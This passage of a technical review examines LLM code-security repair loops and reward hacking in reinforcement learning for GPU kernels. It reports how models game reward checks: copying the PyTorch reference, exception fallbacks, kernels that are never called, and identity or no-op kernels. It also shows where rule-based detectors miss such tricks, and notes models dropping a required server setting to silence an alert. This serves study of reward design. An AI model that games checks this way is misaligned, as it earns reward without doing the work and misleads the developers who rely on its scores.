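- **FDSP** gives the model the program and Bandit's report. The model describes the problem in words, proposes several fixes, and repairs the code with each of them until Bandit has nothing to report. The researchers also ran a version with Semgrep.
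- **PromSec** never shows the model the report. A neural network alters a graph of the program to reduce the number of CWE classes that Bandit finds, and the model rewrites the code to match the graph.
- **Comment** and **Steering**, which the researchers introduced, intervene while the model is still writing.

Steering works as follows:

1. After each line, the software runs Semgrep, provided that the code so far parses.
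2. If Semgrep raises an alert, the software stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. It adds the alert to the end of the prompt, together with a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote in advance for that rule. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the shortened program.
5. If the same alert comes back in the next round, the software deletes the whole program and starts again, with the alert still in the prompt.

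The full restart is useful because a model that has imported a package tends to use it. The Comment strategy instead puts the alert in the code. The model introduces each block with a comment about what it will do next. After an alert, the software goes back to the last such comment before the flagged line and inserts another comment, "I will avoid this issue:", followed by Semgrep's message. Unlike constrained decoding, neither strategy needs access to the model's probabilities.

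The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, a newer and much larger model. Every strategy ran for at most five rounds. The main measure was the *combined rate*, the share of tasks for which the final program both worked and was secure according to the oracle.

### Gains for one model on one benchmark

The table gives the baseline's combined rate in percent and each strategy's difference from it in percentage points. Bold marks statistically significant differences.

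| Benchmark and model | Baseline | Self-Refine | FDSP | FDSP with Semgrep | PromSec | Comment | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 9.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | −2.9 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 12.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +1.0 | **−6.4** | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 31.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −2.1 | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| BaxBench, Qwen 14B | 4.8 | +1.2 | −4.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
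| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 10.3 | −0.4 | **−10.3** | −1.6 | −1.6 | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 38.9 | −1.2 | **−36.5** | **−14.3** | −0.8 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 31.5 | 0.0 | −4.1 | −4.1 | **−30.1** | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 34.7 | −9.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | **−23.3** | +0.5 | −4.1 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 52.5 | **+11.0** | **+13.7** | +9.1 | −7.8 | −6.8 | **+11.9** |

Only three of the 54 differences are significant gains, all for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, and seven are significant losses. Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any strategy. PromSec's losses may partly reflect the reimplementation. Its developers hadn't released their trained network, so Lunghi and colleagues had to train their own.

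For DeepSeek on RiskyPy, all the strategies made more programs secure but fewer of them work:

| Strategy | Works (%) | Secure (%) | Both (%) | Output tokens, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.3 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 18.3 |
| FDSP | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7 | 88.6 | 61.6 | 8.5 |
| PromSec | 77.6 | 59.4 | 44.7 | 24.1 |
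| Comment | 81.3 | 60.3 | 45.7 | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 1.7 |

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two smaller models that repaired their code whenever Bandit raised an alert. For Qwen3-4B, the share of RiskyPy programs without Bandit alerts rose from 9.9% to 52.5%, while the share that worked fell from 57.4% to 29.7%. For Seed-Coder-8B, the share without alerts rose from 5.0% to 59.4%, while the share that worked fell from 72.3% to 37.6%.

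Steering came close to FDSP's combined rate with less than a fifth of the tokens. Across all models and benchmarks, Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times the baseline's output tokens, because they regenerate only part of a program. FDSP used 1.9 to 9.8 times as many and PromSec 4.7 to 24.1. These figures leave out input tokens, which would raise the totals for the iterative strategies because they send the code again at every call. But using fewer tokens didn't always make Steering faster. DeepSeek wrote a baseline program in one to three seconds, so Steering spent most of its time running Semgrep after every line and restarting the request. It took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as the baseline and was slower than FDSP with Semgrep on all three benchmarks.

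### How much the analyzer contributes

Self-Refine reached 63.5% without any analyzer, less than one percentage point behind Steering. DeepSeek could therefore achieve most of the improvement by reviewing its own code, and a study that compared Steering only with the baseline would have overstated the alerts' effect. The alerts may still have greatly reduced the tokens needed for review, since Self-Refine used nearly 11 times as many as Steering. But they may have contributed less than that comparison suggests, because Steering also adds written security advice for each rule. Comment passes on only Semgrep's message, and it scored 45.7%, below the baseline. No condition gave the model security advice without an alert, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

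A loop also gets more attempts than a single generation, so a fair comparison would give the alternative the same number. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) made this comparison with four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The alternative, similar to the filter in the previous section, was to generate several programs and keep the one with the best score, based largely on an analyzer's results. With four, eight or 16 calls each, the loop clearly beat this method only on the number of issues its own analyzers counted. A language model acting as a judge rated the loop's code lower than the alternative's for all four models.

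The loop also lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, by up to 9.94 percentage points compared with a single attempt. But Kadam found no clear loss on programming contests held after the models were trained, so the drop may reflect the models' probable earlier exposure to HumanEval+ more than a general effect of the loop.

### Lift over the base rate

Alerts can help only if they point to real weaknesses more often than chance. Precision alone doesn't establish this. If 80% of all programs are insecure, a rule that flags programs at random has a precision of about 80%. The proportion of bad programs in the whole set is the *base rate*, and *lift* is precision divided by it:

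lift = P(bad | flagged) / P(bad) = precision / base rate

A lift of 1 means that flagged programs are as likely to be bad as programs overall. In the first section's invented example, half of the flagged programs overflowed, compared with 20% of all programs, so the lift was 2.5.

Lunghi and colleagues compared the alerts with the oracle on the working baseline programs. The last column below is calculated from their figures. The table leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on BaxBench, which wrote only 12 working programs.

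| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure (%) | Flagged (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 14B | 102 | 87.3 | 5.9 | 83.3 | 5.6 | 0.95 |
| SecEvalPlus, Qwen 72B | 280 | 81.1 | 5.4 | 80.0 | 5.3 | 0.99 |
| SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek | 347 | 62.0 | 3.5 | 75.0 | 4.2 | 1.21 |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 67 | 61.2 | 37.3 | 68.0 | 41.5 | 1.11 |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 166 | 41.0 | 34.3 | 38.6 | 32.4 | 0.94 |
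| RiskyPy, Qwen 14B | 53 | 56.6 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 1.06 |
| RiskyPy, Qwen 72B | 181 | 58.0 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 81.0 | 1.06 |
| RiskyPy, DeepSeek | 211 | 45.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 | 93.8 | 1.05 |

On SecEvalPlus, 81.1% of all the working programs were insecure, so a precision of 80% is about what flagging programs at random would achieve. The analyzers caught at most 5.6% of the insecure programs, so even a model that repaired every flagged program perfectly would have left more than 94% of the insecure ones unfixed. DeepSeek's lift of 1.21 is the highest in the table, but it is based on about 12 flagged programs.

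On BaxBench, Semgrep or Bandit flagged about 57 of DeepSeek's 166 working applications. Exploits succeeded against 22 of these (38.6%) and against 46 of the other 109 (42.2%). Applications without alerts were exploited slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance.

The analyzers' recall of 93.8% for DeepSeek on RiskyPy is only slightly better than chance, because they flagged 89.6% of all its working programs. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 89.6% of the insecure ones.

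These figures combine all the rules, so a single rule could still be informative. A flagged program also counts as a correct detection if it has any weakness, even if the alert concerned a harmless line elsewhere, so the alerts may be less accurate than their precision suggests.

### Overcompliance

The most frequent alert on BaxBench was for a server setting that the task required. Semgrep's rule `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` flags servers that listen on `0.0.0.0`, which lets other machines connect, because developers sometimes expose a test server by accident. Listening on `127.0.0.1`, a *loopback* address, would limit access to programs on the same machine. BaxBench's applications run inside a container and its tests connect from outside, so the specification requires `0.0.0.0`.

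In 83 cases, this rule interrupted Steering on a task for which the baseline program had worked. The models removed the required address in 79 of them, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. Two of the three models removed it every time. Lunghi and colleagues use the term *overcompliance* for obeying an alert even when doing so sacrifices something the task requires. Human developers tend to have the opposite problem of learning to ignore false alarms, but that at least leaves the code intact.

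Overcompliance can look like better security, because an exploit can't reach a server that accepts no outside connections. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully exploited dropped from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also dropped, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the combined rate dropped from 38.9% to 28.6%. FDSP rewrote the address so consistently that only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications worked, and no exploit succeeded against any of them.

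Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes as it runs. Many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of the cases where this rule interrupted it. So a model told to use its judgement can decline an alert, but it doesn't do so reliably.

### Replacing an XML parser and removing eval

When an alert does point to a weakness, the difficulty of the repair matters. Python's standard XML parser can be vulnerable to maliciously constructed files, and Semgrep's rule `use-defused-xml` recommends a hardened replacement. The repair is often a change to one line:

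```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET      # flagged
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET     # replacement
```

The calls to `ET.parse` further down can stay as they are. Now suppose a calculator passes the user's formula to `eval`. To remove `eval`, the model has to write code that reads numbers, operators and parentheses and applies the operators in the right order. It might instead use `ast.literal_eval`, a safe function with a similar name. That would clear the alert but break the calculator, because `ast.literal_eval` accepts only plain values and rejects `2*3`.

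For each rule that interrupted Steering, Lunghi and colleagues counted the cases *solved* (the baseline program worked but was insecure, and the new one worked and was secure) and *broken* (the baseline program worked and the new one didn't).

| Rule and model | Cases | Solved | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML parser, Qwen 14B | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| XML parser, Qwen 72B | 99 | 9 | 6 |
| XML parser, DeepSeek | 99 | 30 | 2 |
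| `eval`, Qwen 14B | 19 | 0 | 6 |
| `eval`, Qwen 72B | 63 | 2 | 23 |
| `eval`, DeepSeek | 33 | 21 | 0 |

Replacing the parser did more good than harm for two of the three models. Removing `eval` did more good than harm only for DeepSeek, which removed `eval` more successfully than it replaced the parser. The Qwen models could delete the flagged call but often failed to write a working program using its replacement, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller one. DeepSeek differs from the Qwen models in age and family as well as size, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

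Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering, and only six did so in ten or more cases for any model. Semgrep's severity rating for a rule didn't predict whether its alerts helped. The rules about replacing the parser and avoiding shell commands all have the highest severity, but alerts about shell commands did more harm than good for every model.

The count of broken programs is probably too low. The researchers checked for the "did nothing" category before checking whether the program had broken, and that category includes every case in which the baseline program was already secure. A secure program that stopped working would therefore count as "did nothing". This would explain why DeepSeek with Steering had about 45 fewer working applications on BaxBench over three runs, while only 18 cases under the network rule counted as broken.

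### Fewer alerts without more security

Whether the strategies appear to work depends heavily on the measure. Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP respond directly to alerts, and each ran on RiskyPy with three models, giving 12 comparisons with the baseline. The share of programs that work and have no alerts improved significantly in all 12, by between 12.3 and 48.4 percentage points. The share that work and are secure according to the judge improved significantly in only two, FDSP and Steering, both with DeepSeek.

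With only 73 tasks, the study could have missed some real gains. For example, FDSP with Semgrep raised DeepSeek's combined rate by 9.1 points, but the increase was not significant. Still, seven of the 12 changes in the combined rate were negative, so a larger sample would be unlikely to turn them all into gains.

A program can lose its alerts without becoming more useful if it stops working or if it still has a weakness that the analyzer doesn't detect. When Qwen2.5-Coder-14B used FDSP with Semgrep, the share of programs that Semgrep flagged fell from 74.0% to 1.4%. Of all its programs, 46.6% then worked without alerts, while 52.0% had no alerts but were broken. Under Steering, between 8.6% and 12.1% of the RiskyPy cases produced a working program that no longer triggered the rule but was still insecure. Some of these had an unrelated weakness from the start. In others, the model may have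 replaced the flagged code with something equally dangerous that the rule doesn't match, which would be harder for a later reviewer to find.

Checking repairs with a second analyzer is of limited help because it may have the same blind spots as the first. *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), which introduced FDSP, reported that Bandit's feedback improved GPT-4's code by about 30% when scored with Bandit, but only modestly when scored with CodeQL. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues treated Semgrep as an independent check on repairs guided by Bandit, and it appeared to confirm the gain. But Bandit and Semgrep have similar rules for the most common patterns on these benchmarks, including `eval` and XML parsing, and Lunghi and colleagues found that the two tools' results on RiskyPy rose and fell together.

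### Suppressing a false alarm

If the alert is wrong, the best response is to leave the code alone and record why. Most analyzers allow this. In SonarQube, the comment `//NOSONAR` at the end of a line turns off every alert on that line. One Java project in the CodeCureAgent study contains this function:

```java
return compareNewerIsLower(version2, version1); //NOSONAR Intentional param inversion
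```

The arguments were reversed on purpose because the function returns the opposite comparison. SonarQube flagged them as being in the wrong order, but swapping them would have introduced a bug.

CodeCureAgent, which added this comment, is a coding agent that decides whether an alert is right before it changes anything. It can search the project and read the rule's documentation, and must then answer whether the analyzer applied the rule correctly, whether the developer might have broken the rule on purpose, and whether the code can be repaired without breaking the program. If it decides that the alert is real, it repairs the code. Otherwise, it suppresses the alert. The software accepts the change only if the project compiles, the alert is gone, no new alert appears, and all the tests pass.

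Joos and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 alerts from 106 Java projects. It classified 304 alerts as false alarms, and 968 of its 1,000 changes passed all the checks, at an average cost of 2.9 cents per alert. Without the checks, it would have accepted 249 changes that failed to compile, left the alert in place, caused a new one, or broke a test.

But the checks can't detect a wrong suppression. A suppression comment removes the alert without changing what the program does, so it can't break the build or a test. When one of the researchers inspected 291 alerts by hand, 81 of the 100 suppressions were correct. The other 19 hid real problems, out of about 205 in the sample. Most of the alerts concerned style and maintainability, and only 1.2% concerned vulnerabilities, so the error rate for security alerts could be different.

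A suppression can also hide more than the developer intended. `//NOSONAR` hides problems introduced later on the same line, and an annotation on a whole class can turn off a rule for code added to that class later.

Lunghi and colleagues propose requiring a model to either fix an alert or explain, citing the specification, why the task needs the flagged behaviour. They haven't tested this. It would suit the network address alert well, because the model could quote the part of the specification that asks for `0.0.0.0`. Software could check that the quote appears in the specification, but not that it justifies the flagged line. If the loop accepted any explanation, the model could end it by writing one, just as it could by adding `//NOSONAR`. Someone else would have to judge the explanations, although reading a short one usually takes less work than investigating the alert from scratch.

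When developers can foresee a conflict, it is simpler to keep the alert from reaching the model. For example, a team that runs its servers in containers can switch off the rule about `0.0.0.0` for those projects. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such conflicts and passing on only alerts with a clear, local repair. Based on their results, few rules would remain, because replacing the XML parser was the only repair that did more good than harm for more than one model.

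## Rules in a training reward: the case of GPU kernels

A repair loop applies a rule to one program at a time, whereas a rule in a training reward influences every program the model writes afterwards. GPU kernels are a well-documented case because training on them has repeatedly produced models that earn the reward without writing a useful kernel.

### Why the tests accept a copy

The model receives a short PyTorch program, such as a convolution followed by three simpler functions, and has to write a faster version with its own kernels. Researchers usually take the tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks. *Fusion*, which combines several operations in one kernel, often speeds up Level 2 programs because the chip doesn't have to store and reload intermediate results.

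The scoring software runs the new program and the original on the same random inputs. If the outputs match, it compares the running times. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave each correct program the score

S = 0.3 + (running time of the PyTorch program / running time of the new program)

and each incorrect program a score of 0.

The easiest way to pass is to copy the original PyTorch program. The copy's output is correct by definition and its relative speed is 1, so it scores 1.3, while a genuine kernel that runs at half of PyTorch's speed scores only 0.8. More tests of the output wouldn't catch the copy, because they all compare it with PyTorch's answer. The policy that the model must write the kernel itself concerns how the program gets its answer, so developers can only enforce it by inspecting the code or recording what the program runs.

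*Reward hacking* means earning a training reward or a score without doing the intended task. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. Copies can become more common simply because they score well.

### What optimization does to a rule

In the simplest version of Baronio and colleagues' training, the software samples 16 programs for a task and calculates an *advantage* for each one, which compares its score r with the rest of the group:

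advantage = (r − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training then makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 15 of the 16 programs fail and score 0, while the last one copies the PyTorch code and scores 1.3. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the copy's advantage is about 3.9. If the copy scored 0.1 instead, the mean and the standard deviation would shrink in proportion, and the advantage would still be about 3.9. A rule therefore has to lower the copy's score to that of a failed program, because a smaller deduction has no effect in a group like this.

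If one of the 15 failures were a genuine kernel running at half of PyTorch's speed, its advantage would be about 1.9 and the copy's about 3.3. Training would reinforce both, but the copy more strongly. Baronio and colleagues observed that reward hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model, because the copies are then likely to be the only programs with a positive reward.

A filter doesn't change the model, so the filter's precision and recall stay the same, but training changes the programs that the rule checks. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 programs are copies and that a rule catches 95 of them, a recall of 95%. Copies like those 95 score zero and become rarer, while copies like the five that the rule misses score 1.3 and become more common. After enough training, nearly all the remaining copies could be of the kind that the rule misses, and the same rule's recall would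 then be close to zero.

False alarms in a reward also have a lasting effect. A filter that wrongly rejects a good program wastes one sample, but a reward that wrongly penalizes one teaches the model to avoid that kind of program. The developers may never notice, because the trained model no longer triggers the rule.

### Banning torch.nn, try and pass

Baronio and colleagues began with small models, including one with 7 billion parameters, and found three kinds of reward hacking. They responded by giving zero reward to any program that contained certain words:

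- `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`, the modules that hold PyTorch's ready-made network operations, because the model had copied the original code;
- `try` or `except`, because the model had wrapped a faulty kernel in an exception handler that fell back on PyTorch;
- `pass`, because the model had defined a class that inherited everything from the original and added nothing.

Baronio and colleagues also switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, so that more groups would contain a genuine kernel. But on Level 2 tasks, it wrote kernels for the simple operations and left the convolution, which takes most of the computation, to PyTorch. They counted this as reward hacking too, and extended the ban to all of PyTorch's functional operators.

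The actual check for `torch.nn` must have been narrower than the ban the paper describes. A plain text search would have rejected the prompt's own example answer, which imports `torch.nn` and subclasses `nn.Module`. The prompt also allows parameters, containers and initialization functions from the module, and a successful kernel printed in the paper uses some of them.

One failure left no sign in the code, so a list of banned words would not have caught it. A bug in KernelBench's scoring software could give a new program memory that still held the original program's answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed the bug by running the new program before the original.

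The trained model, Kevin, solved 82% of 100 new tasks when it had 16 parallel runs of eight attempts each, compared with 56% for QwQ-32B. The average speed of its best programs, counting unsolved tasks as zero, rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's. These results don't show how much the bans contributed, because there is no comparison with a model trained without them.

### Legitimate uses of try and pass

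In Python, `pass` is a statement that does nothing. Programmers need it where the grammar requires a statement but there is nothing to do, as in an exception class that needs only a name. The `try` statement is just as ordinary, and a program may use it to release memory when a computation fails or to report an error more clearly.

A plain text search would reject even more. Programmers often describe GPU algorithms by how many times they go through the data, so a comment such as "second pass: divide by the sum" could make a correct kernel lose its entire reward. A syntax-tree matcher would ignore the comment but still reject the exception class.

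The rule probably does little harm on kernel tasks, because the answer is a short program that rarely needs to handle exceptions, and the model can safely leave out a comment. It would be a bad rule for a model that writes ordinary applications, where missing files and broken connections are routine. A model trained only on kernels might also carry the habit over to other code, and checking for that would need a separate test.

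A better rule for the third kind of hacking would check the syntax tree and fail any answer whose class inherits from the original class. The researchers objected to that inheritance, and `pass` was incidental. This rule would catch the inheritance even without `pass`, and it would allow other uses of `pass`.

### Requiring the @triton.jit decorator

Other researchers required code to contain certain text instead of banning text. In Triton, a programmer marks a function as a kernel by writing the decorator `@triton.jit` above it. AutoTriton, a model with 8 billion parameters, received no reward in training for code that lacked this decorator. The rule ensures that the program contains a function marked as a kernel, but not that the program uses it.

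*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first checks for the decorator, as before, then checks whether the kernel does the computation. For the second check, a linter looks for calls to the kernel and flags reliance on PyTorch's modules. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, then judges whether the code really implements the task. A program that fails either check gets no reward, even if its output is correct.

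They scored several models with and without the second check. Each model had ten attempts per task, and the table shows the percentage of tasks for which at least one attempt counted as correct. TritonRL has two versions because its developers first trained the base model on examples from either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Model | Level 1, without second check | Level 1, with it | Level 2, without second check | Level 2, with it |
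|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 examples only | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| TritonRL, from DeepSeek-R1 examples | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS examples only | 73 | 64 | 25 | 13 |
| TritonRL, from GPT-OSS examples | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87 | 81 | 81 | 15 |

AutoTriton's score on Level 2 falls from 94% to 1% when the kernel itself has to do the computation. A large gap can also appear without training against a weak rule, since GPT-OSS 120B, a general model not trained for this reward, drops from 81% to 15%. On Level 2, models often write a kernel for one operation and leave the rest to PyTorch, perhaps because that is a sensible way to get a working program.

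Woo and colleagues also compared AutoTriton with its base model. On Level 1, AutoTriton wrote more programs with a kernel that didn't do the work. They suggest that training without a thorough check can encourage such shortcuts. However, KernelLLM showed the same increase after training only on example programs, without reinforcement learning. Some of AutoTriton's increase may therefore come from the examples in its training and not from the reward.

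TritonRL's small gap on Level 1 is encouraging, but its developers measured it with the same checks they used in the reward. If training had taught the model to write programs that wrongly pass the linter and the judge, those programs would count as correct in both Level 1 columns.

### Six failure types and a reachability check

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company Makora trained GPT-5 to write Triton code. They sorted the reward hacking they saw into six types:

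- **Baseline kernel:** the program calls PyTorch's own operation.
- **Identity kernel:** PyTorch computes the result, and the custom kernel only copies it.
- **No-op kernel:** the custom kernel does arithmetic that leaves the values unchanged.
- **Unused output:** the custom kernel runs, but the program ignores its result.
- **Ghost optimization:** the custom kernel is in a branch that never runs.
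- **Forgotten kernel:** the program defines a kernel and never calls it.

Their first defence is a *reachability analysis*, which works on the syntax tree:

1. It lists all the kernels that the program defines.
2. It starts at the class that the scoring software will run and collects every name mentioned there.
3. If a name belongs to another function or class in the file, it collects the names mentioned in that one too, and continues until it finds nothing new.
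4. If none of the kernels is among the collected names, the program scores zero.

Tehrani and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the program launches a kernel, but the steps only show that the program mentions one. Lint also treated a mention as evidence of use. The analysis catches a forgotten kernel, and a baseline kernel if the program defines no other. It passes a ghost optimization, because the program mentions the kernel. It also passes the three remaining types, in which the kernel runs but contributes nothing.

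A GPT-5 judge has to catch these. Its prompt lists the known types and includes a label for unknown ones, so unlike a fixed rule, it can flag a program that fits none of the descriptions. But GPT-5 is also the model that Makora was training, so the judge may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the programs. Woo and colleagues' judge also came from the same family as their trained model.

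Makora also removed a few tasks from the original KernelBench that could be solved without real computation, such as by filling the output with a constant. A program that does this doesn't break any rule about kernels, so removing the task is the better remedy.

Makora's reward compares programs with TorchInductor, PyTorch's compiler, which is harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch. The reward still gives any correct program at least 0.31 out of 1, however slow it is, so a copy that got past the defences would be well rewarded. With training, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in one attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share on which it beat TorchInductor rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. The paper doesn't report how often reward hacking occurred before or after training, so it doesn't show how well either defence worked.

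### Tracing calls and permitting only listed functions

The most elaborate static rules come from Huawei. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, trained a model to write kernels for the company's Ascend chips. Their verifier parses each program into a syntax tree and rejects it if:

- it has no kernel, or only kernels with empty bodies;
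- the main function never calls a kernel, either directly or through helper functions in the same file;
- the main function calls anything except the kernel and a list of permitted utilities, which allocate memory or change the shape of data;
- every kernel it launches is a placeholder, meaning that it only loads values and stores them again.

The third rule is an allowlist, like the one in the linter for Meta's chips. It is the most effective rule because it stops PyTorch from doing the computation, so the kernel has to do it. An identity kernel, a no-op kernel and an unused output all rely on another part of the program to compute the real answer.

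Other rules block attempts to get around the list, such as looking up a PyTorch function by a name held in a string. One forbids the program from calculating tables of certain mathematical functions on the main processor and passing them to the kernel. Programmers sometimes use such tables to save the chip from repeating a calculation, so this rule probably rejects some legitimate optimizations.

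A program receives a reward of 0.02 for passing the static rules, 0.15 for compiling, up to 0.60 for the share of test cases it passes, 0.13 for passing all of them, and up to 0.40 for speed. The 0.02 is small, but a program that breaks a rule also gets nothing from the later stages, because verification stops at the first failure.

It makes sense to give only a small reward for passing a check. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded programs that merely compiled or ran, their model began to produce kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. Such a program can still receive 0.17 out of a possible 1.30 under Huawei's reward.

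Zhou and colleagues also tightened the comparison of outputs. They found that the usual tolerance for rounding errors let some incorrect kernels pass. In training, a loose tolerance is as much a gap as a name missing from a ban list, because the model earns the full reward for a slightly wrong answer.

They tested their software by giving it to an untrained model, Qwen3.6-35B. The number of tasks the model solved rose from 49 to 71 out of 100 on Level 1 and from 7 to 34 on Level 2, but fell from 4 to 2 out of 50 on Level 3. The software included compiler messages, speed measurements and a library of documentation about the chip, as well as the static rules. They switched all of these on together, so the rules' share of the gain is unknown.

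### Recording which kernels run

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) enforces the policy while the program runs. Its test environment records every Triton kernel that a program launches. It runs each program in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because a program can behave differently in each. The environment marks a program as incorrect if it launches no Triton kernel in either mode.

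This shows whether the kernel ran this time, which is all the environment needs. Reachability analysis would have to determine whether a branch can ever run, which is undecidable in general. The drawback is that the environment must execute code that may crash the chip, so it runs each program in a separate process.

The next table applies four rules, as their papers describe them, to a typical program of each of Makora's types. Each program is assumed to define at most one kernel and to use PyTorch to compute the real answer.

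| Failure type | Decorator present | Kernel reachable | Huawei's static rules | Kernel launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Forgotten kernel | **miss** | caught | caught | caught |
| Ghost optimization | **miss** | **miss** | caught | caught |
| Identity kernel | **miss** | **miss** | caught | **miss** |
| No-op kernel | **miss** | **miss** | caught | **miss** |
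| Unused output | **miss** | **miss** | caught | **miss** |

The launch record misses the last three types because the kernel does run. Huawei's rules catch all six in theory, but only by forbidding the use of PyTorch for any of the computation.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters both with and without the launch check. They measured the share of each version's Level 2 programs that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, and applied the check when scoring both. The version trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 steps, while the other kept improving and ended well ahead. This is the clearest evidence in any of these papers that a rule in the reward made the trained model better at the real task.

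They also tracked how often a larger, 14-billion-parameter version wrote programs that counted as hacking. On Level 2, the share fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. On Level 1, it was 1.7% for the trained model and about 10% for AutoTriton, whose reward had required only the decorator. As with TritonRL, the measurement appears to rely on the same check as the reward, so the fall to 3% doesn't rule out an increase in identity kernels, no-op kernels or unused outputs.

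### Real kernels for trivial work

A milder problem remained after programs were required to launch a kernel. The model would write a real kernel for a trivial step, such as a summation, and leave everything else to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this *lazy optimization*. Such a program satisfies the launch rule but runs at about PyTorch's speed. In one example, the custom kernel took up far less than 1% of the running time on the GPU.

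The problem shows up at higher speed requirements. On Level 2, 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. In Liu and colleagues' own training, the first measure kept rising, while the second levelled off after about 100 steps.

They responded by adding a term to the reward for correct programs:

reward = 1 + speedup + (time spent in the custom kernels / total time on the chip)

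The last term lies between 0 and 1, and Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3. Before training, they also discard most programs whose kernels take up little of the running time. They discard every program where this share is below 30%, give one at 35% an even chance of being kept, and keep every program above 40%.

Under this formula, a model can still gain by writing slow kernels that take up more of the running time, although the paper argues that the speedup term outweighs the new one and prevents this. Suppose the original program takes 10 milliseconds. A version that takes 9 milliseconds, 1 of them in its custom kernel, gets a reward of 1 + 1.11 + 0.11, or 2.22. A version that does all the work in a custom kernel and takes 12 milliseconds gets 1 + 0.83 + 1, or 2.83, even though it is slower than the original. When programs run at close to PyTorch's own speed, the new term can determine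 which one gets the higher reward.

The new term and the discarding seem to have helped, as the share of programs at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch rose clearly above its earlier plateau. The finished 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.6% on Level 2, close to GPT-5's 28.6%. But when Liu and colleagues compiled the original programs with PyTorch's compiler before comparing speeds, the two figures dropped to 1.9% and 3.6%. An existing tool could therefore have achieved much of the measured speedup.

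Dr. Kernel and Kevin also enforce different policies. In Dr. Kernel, Liu and colleagues present as a success a program in which custom kernels account for 86% of the time on the chip and PyTorch still performs a convolution. They explain that a small model can hardly compete with Nvidia's own library at convolutions. Kevin's rules would give this program a reward of zero. That may be right if the goal is to teach a model to write kernels, but if the goal is a faster program, the rule penalizes good engineering, because the library is the better choice for the convolution.

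### Does punishing detected hacking reduce the rest?

A developer who adds a rule to the reward wants the model to learn the policy behind it, so that violations the rule can't detect become rarer too. The evidence in these papers on whether this happens is limited and mostly discouraging.

AutoTriton's training penalized programs without a decorator, but the model still often wrote kernels that did no useful work. Liu and colleagues penalized programs that launched no kernel, but lazy optimization persisted until they changed the reward again. In both cases the model satisfied the rule without following the wider policy behind it.

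The results for TritonRL are more mixed. Its first stage of training used examples of both single and combined operations, but the reinforcement learning used only single ones. Its developers also tested it on Level 2. For the version that started from DeepSeek-R1's examples, reinforcement learning raised the share of Level 2 tasks solved with a genuine kernel from 13% to 23%, while the share solved only if the second check was switched off stayed at 54%. For the version that started from GPT-OSS's examples, the latter share fell from 12% to 7%. So the model became better at writing kernels for harder tasks, but its reliance on PyTorch fell only in the version that started from GPT-OSS's examples.

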